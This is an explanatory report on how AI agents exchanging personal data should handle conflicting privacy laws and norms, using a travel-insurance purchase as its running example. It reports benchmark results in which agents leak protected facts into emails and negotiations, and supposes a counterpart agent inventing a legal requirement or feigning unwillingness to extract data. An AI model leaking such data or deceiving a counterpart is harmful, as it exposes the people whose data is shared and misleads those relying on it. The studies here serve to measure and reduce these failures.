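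District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The two sides then agreed to end it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever the users were.

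The stipulation gives no reason for the European exception, but it exempted most of the data whose preservation could have conflicted with European deletion rights. The conflict never arose for customers with a zero data retention agreement, because OpenAI did not store their conversations.

The wider dispute over the logs continued in January 2026, when Stein affirmed a ruling that OpenAI must give the publishers 20 million logs despite its privacy objections, as National Law Review reported. In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions, alleging among other things that OpenAI had misdescribed a store of logs that were already de-identified and searchable. If that is true, the publishers' need for evidence and the users' privacy may have been easier to reconcile than the court believed.

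### Disagreements that only look like contradictions

Two agents can seem to conflict because they use a word differently. Financial account details, for example, are sensitive under the PIPL but are not in the GDPR's special categories. One company may call a file anonymous once it has replaced the names with codes, but under the GDPR the file is still personal data for anyone who can reasonably link the codes to people. Different definitions can also hide a real conflict, if both agents agree to "anonymised data only" but mean different files.

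To find out, the agents can stop using the word and list the actual fields and who holds any key. If they then agree on what the sender may send, they only disagreed about a word. They still can't tell from the list which definition a court would apply, and that definition can be far from what the law's drafters probably meant, as the American reading of "statutory duties" in the PIPL shows.

An agent may also not know about a rule that the other is following. The assistant might insist on deletion after a year because it doesn't know of an Indian regulation that requires a longer period. It can ask the other agent for the law's name, the section and the date it took effect, then read the official text. It should check whether the provision is in force, whether it covers this company and this data, and whether it sets a minimum or a maximum retention period. It may find that the two rules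 contradict each other, when one had only seemed stricter. The assistant can't be sure it has found every rule, particularly since contracts and company policies are often private.

A rule that an agent doesn't recognise is sometimes just newer than the ones it knows. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) proves that, in its formal system, a later prohibition overrides an earlier obligation from the same source if it covers the same behaviour. So if an insurer first requires something and later prohibits it, an agent can treat the prohibition as an update. It can't do this with a German law and an Indian law, because the newer law doesn't repeal the older one.

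The claimed rule may also not exist. The insurer's agent might say that Indian law requires two years of appointments when its principal just wants the data, when its language model made the law up, or when it has mistaken company policy for law. At first, the assistant can't tell an invented rule from a real one it doesn't know. Asking for a citation will expose many inventions, since the cited section may not exist or may concern something else. Wang's question also helps, because an honest agent may admit that its company could accept less but prefers not to.

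The other agent may fail to cite a real rule because it is badly informed, so a missing citation doesn't prove that there is no rule. A court order may also be fake even when the citation is correct. When companies doubt whether an international agreement exists, the Board suggests that they consult a national authority such as the justice or foreign ministry. An assistant in the middle of a purchase usually can't wait for a reply, so it may have to record the claim as unverified.

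### The conflicts in the Berlin purchase

The table sorts the main disagreements in the purchase. The last three rows add possible events to the original example.

| Disagreement | Kind | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's policy is to ask for two years of appointments; the assistant may send only what the task needs | Stricter and looser | A law that requires the assistant's side to disclose them |
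| The insurer wants the partner's details; the partner isn't travelling and European law seems to offer no ground for the transfer | Stricter and looser | The partner joins the policy or gives valid consent |
| The insurer keeps files for seven years; the GDPR allows no longer than necessary | Stricter and looser if seven years is company policy | An Indian law that sets seven years as a minimum could make it a contradiction |
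| The insurer's agent says that Indian law requires the appointments | Unknown rule or invented one | The text of the law |
| The insurer promises to send the underwriter only "anonymised" files | Possibly a difference in definition | A list of the fields and of who holds the key |
| An American court orders the underwriter to preserve a file that European law requires it to delete | Contradiction | A legal exception, or a narrower order |

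The insurer's agent must ask for the appointments, and the assistant must withhold them. These duties don't contradict each other, because both agents can comply if no sale takes place. Although the traveller wants insurance, nobody has a legal duty to buy or sell this policy.

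## Judging a disclosure by its context

An agent can obey every applicable law and still disclose something it shouldn't. Suppose the traveller's assistant is arranging a family dinner and tells a cousin about the sister's diagnosis to explain why she will leave early. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so the traveller has probably broken no law. The sister would still have good reason to be angry, because she meant the news for one person.

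Contextual integrity explains her anger better than the law does. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), an article on public surveillance. Older theories had trouble explaining how a loyalty card or street camera could invade privacy by recording facts that were hardly secret. Nissenbaum argued that every setting has its own norms for personal information, and that breaking them violates privacy even in public. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains the article's two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness govern what people reveal in a setting, so a patient tells a doctor about symptoms but not salary. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go afterwards.

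### One disclosure in five terms

The theory of contextual integrity now uses a single template for privacy norms. According to *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), a complete norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the data subject, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as "with consent", "in confidence" or "because the law requires it".

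In the Berlin purchase, the assistant (sender) might give the insurer (recipient) the traveller's (data subject) medication list (information type), in confidence and only to price this policy (condition). Most people would find that normal, but changing any one of these five terms can make the disclosure unacceptable.

| Term changed | New value | Why most people would object |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The traveller's pharmacy, without being asked | Pharmacists owe their customers confidentiality |
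| Recipient | The traveller's employer | An employer has no part in the purchase and could use the list against the traveller |
| Data subject | The partner, who is staying at home | The policy doesn't cover the partner |
| Type | Appointments with a couples' counsellor | They have little to do with the medical risk of a trip |
| Condition | The insurer may sell the list to advertisers | The traveller disclosed it to get insurance |

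A change in context can also make a bad disclosure acceptable. If the partner joins the trip and the policy, the insurer has an ordinary reason to ask about the partner's medication.

An agent therefore can't judge a disclosure by the data alone, since the traveller's medication list is the same in the rows for sender, recipient and condition. It also can't assume that withholding is always right. Nissenbaum rejects any presumption against sharing, and an assistant that conceals a heart condition from a travel insurer may leave its principal without valid cover. Consent isn't decisive either, because it is only one of many possible conditions.

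The template has no separate term for what the recipient later does with the data. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add one, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. It would help with the Berlin purchase, since much of the risk comes after the insurer has the file.

Datta also helped formalize the theory in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), which expresses norms in temporal logic. This logic can state what must happen before and after a message. Positive norms allow a transmission and negative norms restrict it. A message complies if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative one, so a disclosure that no norm mentions is not allowed.

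Under HIPAA, the main US law on health records, a clinic may give patients their own psychotherapy notes only if the psychiatrist has already approved. Software can check for that approval before sending anything. But if the condition is that the insurer deletes the list after the trip, software can't confirm compliance until the trip is over. Barth and colleagues could express many requirements of HIPAA and of US laws on children's and financial data. They also reduced several compliance questions to standard procedures that a computer can run, though somebody still has to supply the norms.

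### When norms collide or a practice is new

The medication list belongs to two settings at once. Doctors must keep it confidential, but insurers expect applicants to disclose relevant conditions. When norms conflict like this, Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of the established one, because it probably reflects a compromise people have already reached. To decide whether a competing norm should prevail instead, the evaluator compares the two on the interests of everyone affected, then on ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally on the purposes of the setting.

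The purposes make this more than an ordinary weighing of interests. Patients who fear that their records will reach employers may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the point of health care. Sometimes the purposes justify a disclosure that the data subject objects to, as when a clinic reports an infectious disease to health officials.

New practices have no established norm for an evaluator to favour by default. The evaluator can look for a similar older practice, as scholars once did when they compared search engines with public libraries. Nissenbaum has since accepted that many practices have no reasonable precursor. An evaluator can describe such a practice in the five terms and then assess the interests, values and purposes directly. Buying insurance through an assistant may be an example, since the assistant resembles a broker in some respects and a paper form in others.

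The method gives a plausible answer for the two years of appointments. Insurance pools risk, so the insurer needs to know about serious conditions. But people who expect insurers to read their appointment history might avoid counselling. The assistant should probably disclose current conditions and medication but withhold the appointments.

That answer depends on how much weight each consideration gets, and the theory doesn't assign weights. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis, a law professor, imagines a neutral judge who sincerely tries to apply the theory. The judge has to consider freedom, efficiency, democracy, security, wealth and more, without any ranking of these values against each other or against the purposes of the setting. Diamantis accepts that every theory of privacy contains vague terms, but argues that this one contains more of them than others do.

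An agent's builder could avoid the problem by having someone do the weighing in advance. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could do it instead, using an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 people who might request them. A human gave each document a sensitivity level and a list of roles allowed to see it, and a simple program applied those labels to all 2,520 possible requests. Six models, one of them in two settings, then wrote the labels in place of the human.

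The models chose the same sensitivity level as the human on 78 to 86 per cent of documents, but the same list of permitted roles on only 23 to 80 per cent. A document's contents are good evidence of how sensitive it is, but they don't determine who should see it. Because one person wrote the reference labels, some mismatches may be reasonable disagreements, but the models were also inconsistent. When they labelled the same documents five times from identical instructions, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, and taking a majority vote didn't reliably help.

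Thornton and colleagues also tested models on 214 disclosures from real HIPAA cases. The most accurate model agreed with the courts on 87.8 per cent of them, yet it approved 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. On this evidence, software can apply a written norm, but builders shouldn't rely on a model to work out what the norm is.

### From ConfAIde to AgentCIScope

The best-known early tests of language models against contextual integrity date from 2024. ConfAIde found that models often broke the norms attached to what people had told them. PrivacyLens turned norms into short stories and simulated agent runs, to test how models act rather than how they judge. A year later, PrivaCI-Bench added regulations and court cases, including the HIPAA cases above. Newer benchmarks such as AgentDAM and AgentCIBench test agents on whole tasks in software.

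AgentCIScope, by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), combines these approaches in 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. Each task comes with a privacy contract that the agent never sees. The contract names the people involved, the facts the agent may use and the facts it must protect. For each protected fact, it records the data subject, the type of information and who must not receive the fact. The contract has no separate entry for the transmission principle, which is left to the surrounding scenario.

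A fact had to pass three checks to count as protected:

- **Attribute list.** It had to fit one of 39 types in ten categories, from diagnoses and passport numbers to browsing history.
- **Personas.** A language model judged the disclosure while playing three attitudes to privacy. The "fundamentalist" wants as little sharing as possible, the "pragmatist" accepts what a task needs, and the "unconcerned" persona objects only when something is plainly none of the recipient's business. Each persona judged three times, and the fact stayed in only if all three personas found the disclosure inappropriate.
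- **Policy.** A model read the text of a governing law and confirmed that it prohibited the disclosure. The laws were the GDPR and six US statutes, on subjects such as health, education and credit.

The researchers also made sure that an agent could finish the task without any protected fact, so every leak was unnecessary. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks for an email updating an engineering manager on job candidates. The source files include a note that one applicant disclosed a 2017 misdemeanour during screening. An agent running GPT-6 Astra copied it into the email. The agent wasn't asked to include the note, but it was asked to use the source's wording. The researchers wrote ten kinds of nudge like this one, such as requests for a complete or self-contained document.

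They tested 12 combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that lets the model use tools. The table gives the leak rate for eight of them. The leak rate here is the share of tasks in which at least one protected fact reached someone who shouldn't have it.

| Model and framework | Leak rate, first run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
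| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are much higher than ordinary use would produce, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which a trial agent had already leaked. The differences between agents are more informative than the rates themselves. Every agent completed at least 93 per cent of the tasks, so competence doesn't explain those differences. The framework also matters, since the same Claude model's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

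The agents also protected some kinds of data better than others. On average they leaked 84.7 per cent of personal preferences and 76.5 per cent of booking details, but 29.4 per cent of US social security numbers and 17.1 per cent of credit card details. They seem to judge an item largely by how sensitive it looks, a habit that contextual integrity was meant to correct. In the Berlin purchase, agents like these would probably protect the passport number better than the information in the inbox and calendar.

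A human annotator who reviewed 50 of the tasks agreed with 94.3 per cent of the protected labels. The doubtful cases included telling hotel staff about a guest's preferences and giving a scholarship committee a detailed academic record. AgentCIScope tests one agent at a time, with no counterparty agent pressing it to disclose more.

### Whose norms the labels express

A single model played all three personas, so their agreement is evidence that the model's judgement stays consistent when it changes roles, but little evidence of whether people agree. Requiring all three to agree also removes the disputed disclosures, which are the ones two agents would argue about.

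Surveys of real people have a different weakness. Under the 50 per cent threshold in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, a classroom rule could become the norm even if almost half of the respondents objected. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, critics whom Diamantis cites, argue that norms can miss the concerns of vulnerable people. Most customers would give an insurer their home address without much thought, but someone hiding from a violent former partner might not.

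There is little evidence about how privacy expectations differ between countries. Nissenbaum expects norms to vary between cultures and periods, and acknowledges that many of her own examples come from the contemporary United States. The PIPL and the GDPR list different kinds of data as sensitive, which suggests some variation, but laws are a poor guide to what ordinary people expect. AgentCIScope draws on European and American law and doesn't compare the judgements of people in different countries, so it can't show whether a model's judgements about privacy are closer to those of people in Berlin or Mumbai.

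There is better evidence that norms vary with the model's developer. In Thornton and colleagues' clinic, Anthropic's models wrongly permitted roles two to four times as often as they wrongly left them out. OpenAI's models made the two errors at closer rates, and one left roles out more often than it added them. Two companies that use different models to write their access rules could end up with different privacy policies that neither chose.

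### Learning what one person wants

Even accurate general norms are a poor guide to an individual's privacy decisions. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) used surveys in which people had judged dozens of disclosures, either by smart-home assistants or in education. It gave models 60 of each person's past decisions and asked them to predict ten more. Accuracy was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's approvals that were correct with the share of the person's approvals that the model found. On the smart-home data, GPT-5 scored 27.1 per cent using its own knowledge of norms, 58.4 per cent using norms taken from the survey, and 79.0 per cent using the person's own decisions.

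Their method, ARIEL, adds logic to those past decisions:

1. A language model ranks types of data by sensitivity for this user, and ranks senders, recipients and conditions in a similar way. It fills gaps with general norms.
2. When a request arrives, ARIEL looks for past requests that differ from it in at most one term.
3. Fixed rules carry the old decision over where it logically applies. Someone who gave a bank a full social security number to open an account has implicitly approved giving part of it. A traveller who refused an insurer one month of appointments has implicitly refused two years.
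4. If the past decisions conflict, the majority wins. If there is a tie, or no past decision applies, ARIEL asks the user.

With GPT-5 on the education data, ARIEL raised the F1 score for approvals from 74.4 to 84.8 per cent, cutting the error by 40.6 per cent. But it answered only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests and handed the rest back to the user, while GPT-5 with the ordinary prompt answered 2,961. On the 1,603 requests that ARIEL answered, GPT-5 scored 82.0 per cent when it was just shown the past decisions. Most of the improvement therefore came from recognising which requests were hard. For the three large models across both datasets, ARIEL's advantage on the same requests ranged from 0.1 to 5.4 points.

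Knowing when to ask is still valuable, and the fixed rules let a user trace a decision back to an earlier one. But the method needs a history, so it can't help a new customer much. People also contradict themselves. One participant refused to share bank details when the purpose was making transactions, but agreed when no purpose was stated. ARIEL also learns what users want done with their own data, so the traveller's history wouldn't show what the partner wants.

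### A dispute between two agents

Contextual integrity is hardest to apply when the two sides disagree about what the setting is. The insurer's agent could describe the Berlin purchase as underwriting, where applicants customarily disclose their medical history, while the assistant could describe it as an ordinary travel purchase, where sellers customarily ask for very little. Diamantis illustrates this problem with Google, whose users might be researchers, customers or a product for advertisers, depending on who is describing them. All these descriptions may be accurate, and the theory has no neutral way to choose among them. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum herself expected interested parties to compete over the meaning of "respect for context", which the Obama White House had made a principle of its proposed Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012.

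Diamantis adds that the better-resourced side can change the norms over time, because people judge new practices partly against those that have lasted long enough. Agents could speed this up. If an insurer's agent asks every customer for two years of appointments and most assistants comply, the request will soon look customary. Nissenbaum concedes that established norms may simply favour the powerful and hopes that a careful evaluation would expose this, but two agents in the middle of a sale are unlikely to carry one out.

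The best reply is that people can still use the template to locate their disagreement, which Nissenbaum considers one of the theory's most successful contributions. For example, the five terms show that a street camera changes the condition, since people can no longer see who is watching them. This answers defenders of the camera who argue that nothing has changed because passers-by could always see one another.

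If the two agents each fill in the template for the Berlin purchase, they will agree on more than their descriptions of the setting suggest. Both accept that the assistant may send the insurer the traveller's date of birth and medication list to price a policy. They differ over the appointments, the partner, the seven years and the American underwriter. They should fill it in with company names, data fields and dates, because a label such as "insurer" or "seller" reopens the dispute about the setting.

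Some of those differences may disappear. The insurer might drop the partner's details once it learns that the partner isn't coming, or accept a list of current conditions instead of the appointments. If it insists on the appointments, both agents will know exactly what they disagree about, but the theory won't give either of them a reason that the other must accept.

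## Choosing a default when the rules conflict

Suppose the insurer's agent keeps insisting on two years of appointments. The assistant has looked up the applicable laws and compared the request with what people normally expect, but the two agents still disagree. The assistant now needs a default, a rule to follow when nobody has told it whose rule comes first. Leaving this to the language model's judgement is risky. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that training on one user at a time gives a model no way to settle such conflicts, so it may side with whoever writes most assertively or whose role comes up most often, which could easily be the insurer's agent.

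### Six candidates

The assistant could apply the sender's home rule, the law of the place where the sending agent runs. Its developer can learn that law once and never has to rely on a stranger's account of a foreign one. This works well if the home law is strict. But the Berlin assistant's maker is American, and if the assistant applied California's privacy act, for example, the traveller would get no protection, because that act covers only California residents.

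Following the law that protects the data subject fits the purpose of privacy law better. The partner would keep the same protection wherever the file went, even though neither agent represents the partner. But the agent must know where the data subject is, and the law of that place may not cover the exchange. This default also ignores the insurer's duties in India. An appointment with a couples' counsellor has two data subjects, who may live under different laws.

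Under the strictest-rule default, the assistant follows the most protective applicable rule on each point, such as purpose or retention. One message can satisfy every rule, and nobody has to decide which country's rules take priority. The default loses some sales, and it doesn't work when one law requires what another forbids.

Under bargaining, the agents negotiate within the limits set by the rules. If every rule allows either a doctor's letter or a medication list, the agents can choose the one that suits both sides. But language models tend to reveal private information when they negotiate. *MAGPIE* (2025) had agents negotiate while holding private information, with and without being told which items were private. Telling them made little difference to the leakage rate, 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are more than a year old, but the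 weakness matters for any default that has agents talk more. Bargaining also leaves out the partner's interests, because a bargain reflects those of the two sides that make it.

Refusal is an attractive default because the assistant can usually correct a mistaken refusal later but can't take back a disclosure. Refusing also breaks no rule when nobody has a duty to deal. But it leaves the traveller uninsured, and it doesn't help a company that already holds the data.

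The assistant can also refer the question to a person. The traveller may know of a doctor's letter that would satisfy the insurer, and has the authority to drop the purchase. But the traveller's approval doesn't make an unlawful transfer lawful, the traveller can't consent on the partner's behalf, and people stop reading questions if they get too many.

### How access-control software combines rules

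Security engineers faced a smaller version of this problem long before AI agents. XACML is a standard language for stating who may open which file. OASIS, the industry body that publishes it, gives an example close to the Berlin purchase, in which the owner of some personal information sets part of the disclosure policy, the company that holds the information sets another, and software has to merge the two into one decision.

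Each policy returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (it doesn't cover the request) or Indeterminate (the software couldn't finish the check, perhaps because a fact was missing). A combining algorithm then turns these results into one.

| Algorithm | One policy permits, another denies | One permits; another might deny, but a fact is missing | No policy applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
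| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| First-applicable | Whichever comes first in the list | Permit if the permitting policy comes first, otherwise Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |

For a yes-or-no question, deny-overrides is the strictest-rule default. Under deny-unless-permit, a single permission overrides any number of prohibitions, so an engineer who chose it because its name sounds equally cautious could let the insurer's permissive policy override the GDPR.

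Deny-overrides also leaves a gap when no policy mentions the traveller's sister. It returns NotApplicable, and some other part of the software has to decide whether her diagnosis goes out. Engineers can close this gap by nesting the deny-overrides set inside a deny-unless-permit set, which OASIS describes as particularly useful at the top level, where the software must always give a definite answer. If the top level contains nothing else, the software releases data only when some policy permits it, none denies it, and no missing fact could have produced a denial.

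This design is a good model for the assistant's own checks, but it can't settle the whole dispute. A rule in XACML can only permit or deny, so a court order to hand over a file would have to be written as a permission. Under deny-overrides, any applicable denial would override that permission without the system reporting a contradiction. The standard also leaves the choice of algorithm to whoever writes the policy. Within a company someone makes that choice, but no one makes it for both the assistant and the insurer, so the assistant can run deny-overrides on what it sends while the insurer runs permit-overrides on what it forwards.

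OASIS's draft successor to XACML, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), no longer ties policies to one file format. It keeps the deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable algorithms, and still lets users define their own.

### The higher, the later and the more specific rule

Lawyers have three old maxims for conflicts between rules: the higher rule prevails over the lower (*lex superior*), as a constitution does over a statute; the later over the earlier (*lex posterior*); and the more specific over the more general (*lex specialis*). Researchers who study software agents have borrowed all three. Santos, Zahn and colleagues, in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, compared 26 papers on settling conflicts between agents' norms and found that most methods rank the norms by priority, often using these maxims.

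The maxims work best when all the rules come from one legal system or one company. OpenAI's ranking of instructions by authority is a version of the higher-rule maxim, and within Europe the GDPR prevails over a conflicting German statute. Germany and India share no higher authority unless they have signed a treaty on the point.

The other two maxims also require norms from a common source. Santos and colleagues describe a method by Şensoy and others that applies the later-rule maxim only to norms from the same authority, because dates from different authorities can mislead. The method applies the specific-rule maxim only when both norms belong to the same organisation and one can count as an exception to the other. An Indian insurance regulation may well be more specific than the GDPR, but Indian regulators can't write exceptions to European law.

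An agent may also lack the facts that a maxim depends on. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) gives an example from table manners, where one rule forbids eating with your fingers and another allows it for asparagus. Someone who doesn't know who made these rules, or when, can apply only the specific-rule maxim. The insurer's agent could cause the same problem by quoting two company policies without dates or authors.

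The specific-rule maxim is sometimes applied to rules that don't conflict. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* gives the example of someone who says "you must cook on Monday" and then "helping cook in the morning is optional". These statements are compatible, because a person can cook on Monday without helping anyone in the morning, but earlier researchers gave the second priority because it is more specific. Similarly, if an Indian rule required insurers to obtain evidence of an applicant's health, a doctor's letter might satisfy it, and the traveller could still withhold the appointments. An agent should look for another way to perform a duty before it ranks one rule above another.

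Other methods in the survey by Santos and colleagues narrow a rule instead of ranking it. In one example, one norm forbids an agent to deploy at any value from 5 up to 10, while another obliges it to deploy at a value between 8 and 10. Limiting the prohibition to values from 5 up to 8 removes the overlap. An assistant can narrow a traveller's instructions this way if the traveller agrees, but it can't narrow a statute. A method by Oren and others keeps the largest set of norms that don't conflict and drops the rest. Unless the agent first ranks the norms by source, this method could drop a law to keep five company policies that conflict with it.

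American health law combines the higher-rule maxim with a strictest-rule default. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Preemption of State Law*, a HIPAA requirement normally overrides a contrary state law. But a state law on the privacy of health information survives if it is "more stringent", for example because it forbids a disclosure that HIPAA allows. The US health department's guidance, *How do I know if a state law is "more stringent"*, gives another example, a state law that lets patients inspect their records sooner than HIPAA does. This works because one national government has authority over the whole country and wrote the test for strictness, whereas Germany and India share no such test.

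### Several people in one photograph

The maxims rank rules, but people often disagree about privacy when no rule decides the matter. Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, studied cases where the people in a photograph disagree about who should see it. Social networks at the time applied the uploader's settings.

Their software acts as a mediator. It withholds the photo from any viewer the people in it disagree about, estimates how willing each of them is to give way, and proposes a solution. If somebody rejects the proposal, they have to settle the matter themselves. The estimate uses a scale of friendship from 0, for strangers, up to a maximum $\delta$, which is 5 in the example below. The sensitivity $S$ is roughly how close a friend must be before the person would show them the photo. The importance $I$ is the gap between the threshold for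 the viewer's group of friends and the person's actual closeness to that viewer. If the viewer is in no group, the software uses $S$ as the threshold. Willingness is then

$$W = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\delta - I}{\delta + I} + \frac{\delta - S}{\delta + S}\right)$$

and anything above 0.5 counts as high.

In the paper's example, Bob wants to show a photo of himself and Alice to both Eve and Frank, while Alice wants to show it to neither. The photo's sensitivity for Alice is 2. Her closeness to Eve is 1, so $I = 1$ and her willingness to give way is about 0.55. Frank is a stranger to her, so $I = 2$ and her willingness falls to 0.43. Bob is unwilling to leave out Eve, a close friend, but doesn't mind leaving out Frank. The mediator therefore proposes showing the photo to Eve and not to Frank. It reaches proposals like this by three rules:

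- If everyone is willing to give way, the majority decides, and the uploader gets an extra vote in a tie.
- If the unwilling people all want the same thing, they get it.
- If people on both sides are unwilling, the viewer doesn't see the photo.

Such and Criado tested the mediator on 50 volunteers with ten photographs each. The volunteers imagined being in a picture, chose who could see it, learned that others in the picture disagreed about one person, and said whether they would give way. The mediator matched their answers more often than any fixed voting rule. A veto, which lets one objection block a viewer, came second, followed by majority voting, and letting the uploader decide came last.

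The uploader's choice resembles the default of following the sender's home rule, and the veto resembles the strictest-rule default. The results suggest that people think a serious objection should prevail but don't treat every preference as a serious objection. This counts against a default that gives a mild company preference the same force as a law.

The mediator assumes that people want to accommodate their friends, as earlier studies of social media had found. An insurer has different motives, and it gets what it wants if its agent pretends to be unwilling while the assistant honestly reports that it could give way. The formula also relies on closeness between friends, which has no obvious counterpart in a purchase. And the assistant can't give up the partner's legal protection the way a person can give up a preference. The approach is more useful for choices that remain after both agents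 have satisfied the law, such as whether the insurer gets a medication list or a doctor's letter.

### Kabgere's simulation

Kabgere combined several of these defaults in a simulation. In it, two agents in different places exchange records about people while uncertain which laws apply. Each record has six attributes: the person's region, whether the data is sensitive, what evidence of consent exists, whether the person has opted out, whether the person is a child, and whether the law recognises a legitimate use. Combining the possible values of these attributes gives 240 types of record.

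The sender can choose among 960 forms of transfer, which differ on five dimensions of protection:

1. How much the sender transforms the data, from raw records to aggregates such as averages.
2. The legal basis, up to explicit or parental consent.
3. The transfer mechanism, such as standard contract clauses or a security assessment.
4. How long the recipient keeps the data.
5. How tightly the parties limit its purpose.

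Higher levels are more protective, but claiming one isn't enough. The two companies can rely only on a legal basis that the evidence of consent on file supports, and can use only a mechanism they can actually set up.

Each law in the simulation has a trigger and a minimum level on every dimension. If $K$ is the set of laws whose triggers are present, and law $k$ requires level $\rho_{k,d}$ on dimension $d$, the transfer needs at least

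$$\rho^*_d = \max_{k \in K} \rho_{k,d}$$

on each dimension. If one law requires level 2 on retention and level 1 on purpose, and another requires the reverse, the transfer needs level 2 on both. Aggregates are exempt from all the laws in the model, although real data law isn't always so generous.

The agent must infer a record's true attributes from tags, some missing and some wrong, so it uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each type of record is. It then considers only transfers whose probability of breaking a law is no higher than a set tolerance. It can also pay to ask for consent, arrange a security assessment or check the other side's claims about its safeguards.

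The last step is bargaining. From the remaining transfers, the method chooses the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with no deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed this solution in 1950. The agents can reach it through alternating concessions. Each starts with the offer it likes best, and the one that would lose proportionally less by accepting the other's offer makes a small concession. They repeat this until the offers meet.

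Kabgere ran eight scenarios with settings that made sharing detailed data worthwhile, so the laws often limited what the agents did. The table compares the full method with simpler ones and with an ideal version that is given every fact. Value is the combined benefit to sender and recipient, minus expected fines, in abstract units.

| How the agent chooses | Shared records that broke a rule | Shared records in a form other than aggregates | Value |
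|---|---|---|---|
| The law of the sender's host region | 40.8% | 61% | 7.10 |
| The data subject's citizenship | 13.9% | 33% | 6.23 |
| A random choice among permitted transfers | about 1% | 18% | 4.63 |
| The full method, with bargaining | 0.9% | 26% | 6.14 |
| The ideal version | 0% | 32% | 6.43 |

The random choice used the same beliefs and limits as the full method but didn't bargain. It broke the rules about as rarely, so nearly all the improvement in compliance comes from the strictest-rule limits and the handling of uncertainty. Bargaining raised the value of what the agents shared from 4.63 to 6.14. The choice of bargaining formula seems to matter little. In a separate comparison, three alternatives to Nash's solution came within about 0.1 of its value, although nearly everything shared in that test was an aggregate.

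How well the home rule worked depended on the sender's home law. It broke rules for 84.8 per cent of shared records when the sender ran in a region with no law of its own, and for none when the sender was established in the EU. The citizenship method is a data-subject rule, but it wrongly relies on citizenship instead of residence. It failed worst for non-Europeans living in the EU, with violations in 56.3 per cent of shared records. Kabgere didn't test a method that follows the law of residence, so the simulation can't show how much better that would be.

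The value column has an awkward implication. The home rule scored higher than the ideal version because breaking the law paid. Fines were certain only after an audit, and the audit rate was 30 per cent. Kabgere derives the rate above which obeying pays better:

$$p^* = \frac{\Delta W}{\kappa \sum f}$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the extra value from breaking the law, $\sum f$ is the total of the fines for the laws broken, and $\kappa$ raises those fines for sensitive data. For non-Europeans living in the EU, the citizenship method stopped being profitable at an audit rate of about 37 per cent, a figure interpolated between two measured points. If real regulators check much less often, a company with a careful agent may lose business to one with a careless agent.

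In a further test, India's DPDP Act took effect partway through. An agent that never rechecked the law broke a rule for 28 per cent of shared records after the change. An agent that rechecked with a ten-round delay broke rules at the same rate during the delay, but for only 0.4 per cent of shared records afterwards. Real agents will face this change in May 2027.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

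The low violation rates depend on the settings. The default settings heavily penalise leaking information. Under them, the method broke no rules in five ordinary scenarios, but this was easy because all but 1.2 per cent of the records it shared were in aggregate form, which is exempt. Kabgere calls this result weak evidence and reports that the citizenship method did nearly as well in those scenarios, partly because citizenship matched residence for 90 per cent of the records.

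The tolerance for breaking a rule also matters more than the bargaining. In a mixed global scenario with cheap safeguards, a tolerance of 0.02 led the method to share only aggregates. It broke no rules but lost 1.91 units of value compared with the ideal version. At a tolerance of 0.1, the loss fell to 0.33, but violations rose to 2.0 per cent of shared records. Raising the tolerance to 0.25 brought no further benefit. A designer has to choose the tolerance, and the people whose records are shared in violation of the rules have no say in that choice.

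No configuration of the simulation ran the check on the other side's claims, because the chosen transfers never relied on a doubtful claim. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether such checks work. This is a serious gap for the Berlin purchase, where the assistant depends on the insurer for the facts about its servers, underwriter and retention period.

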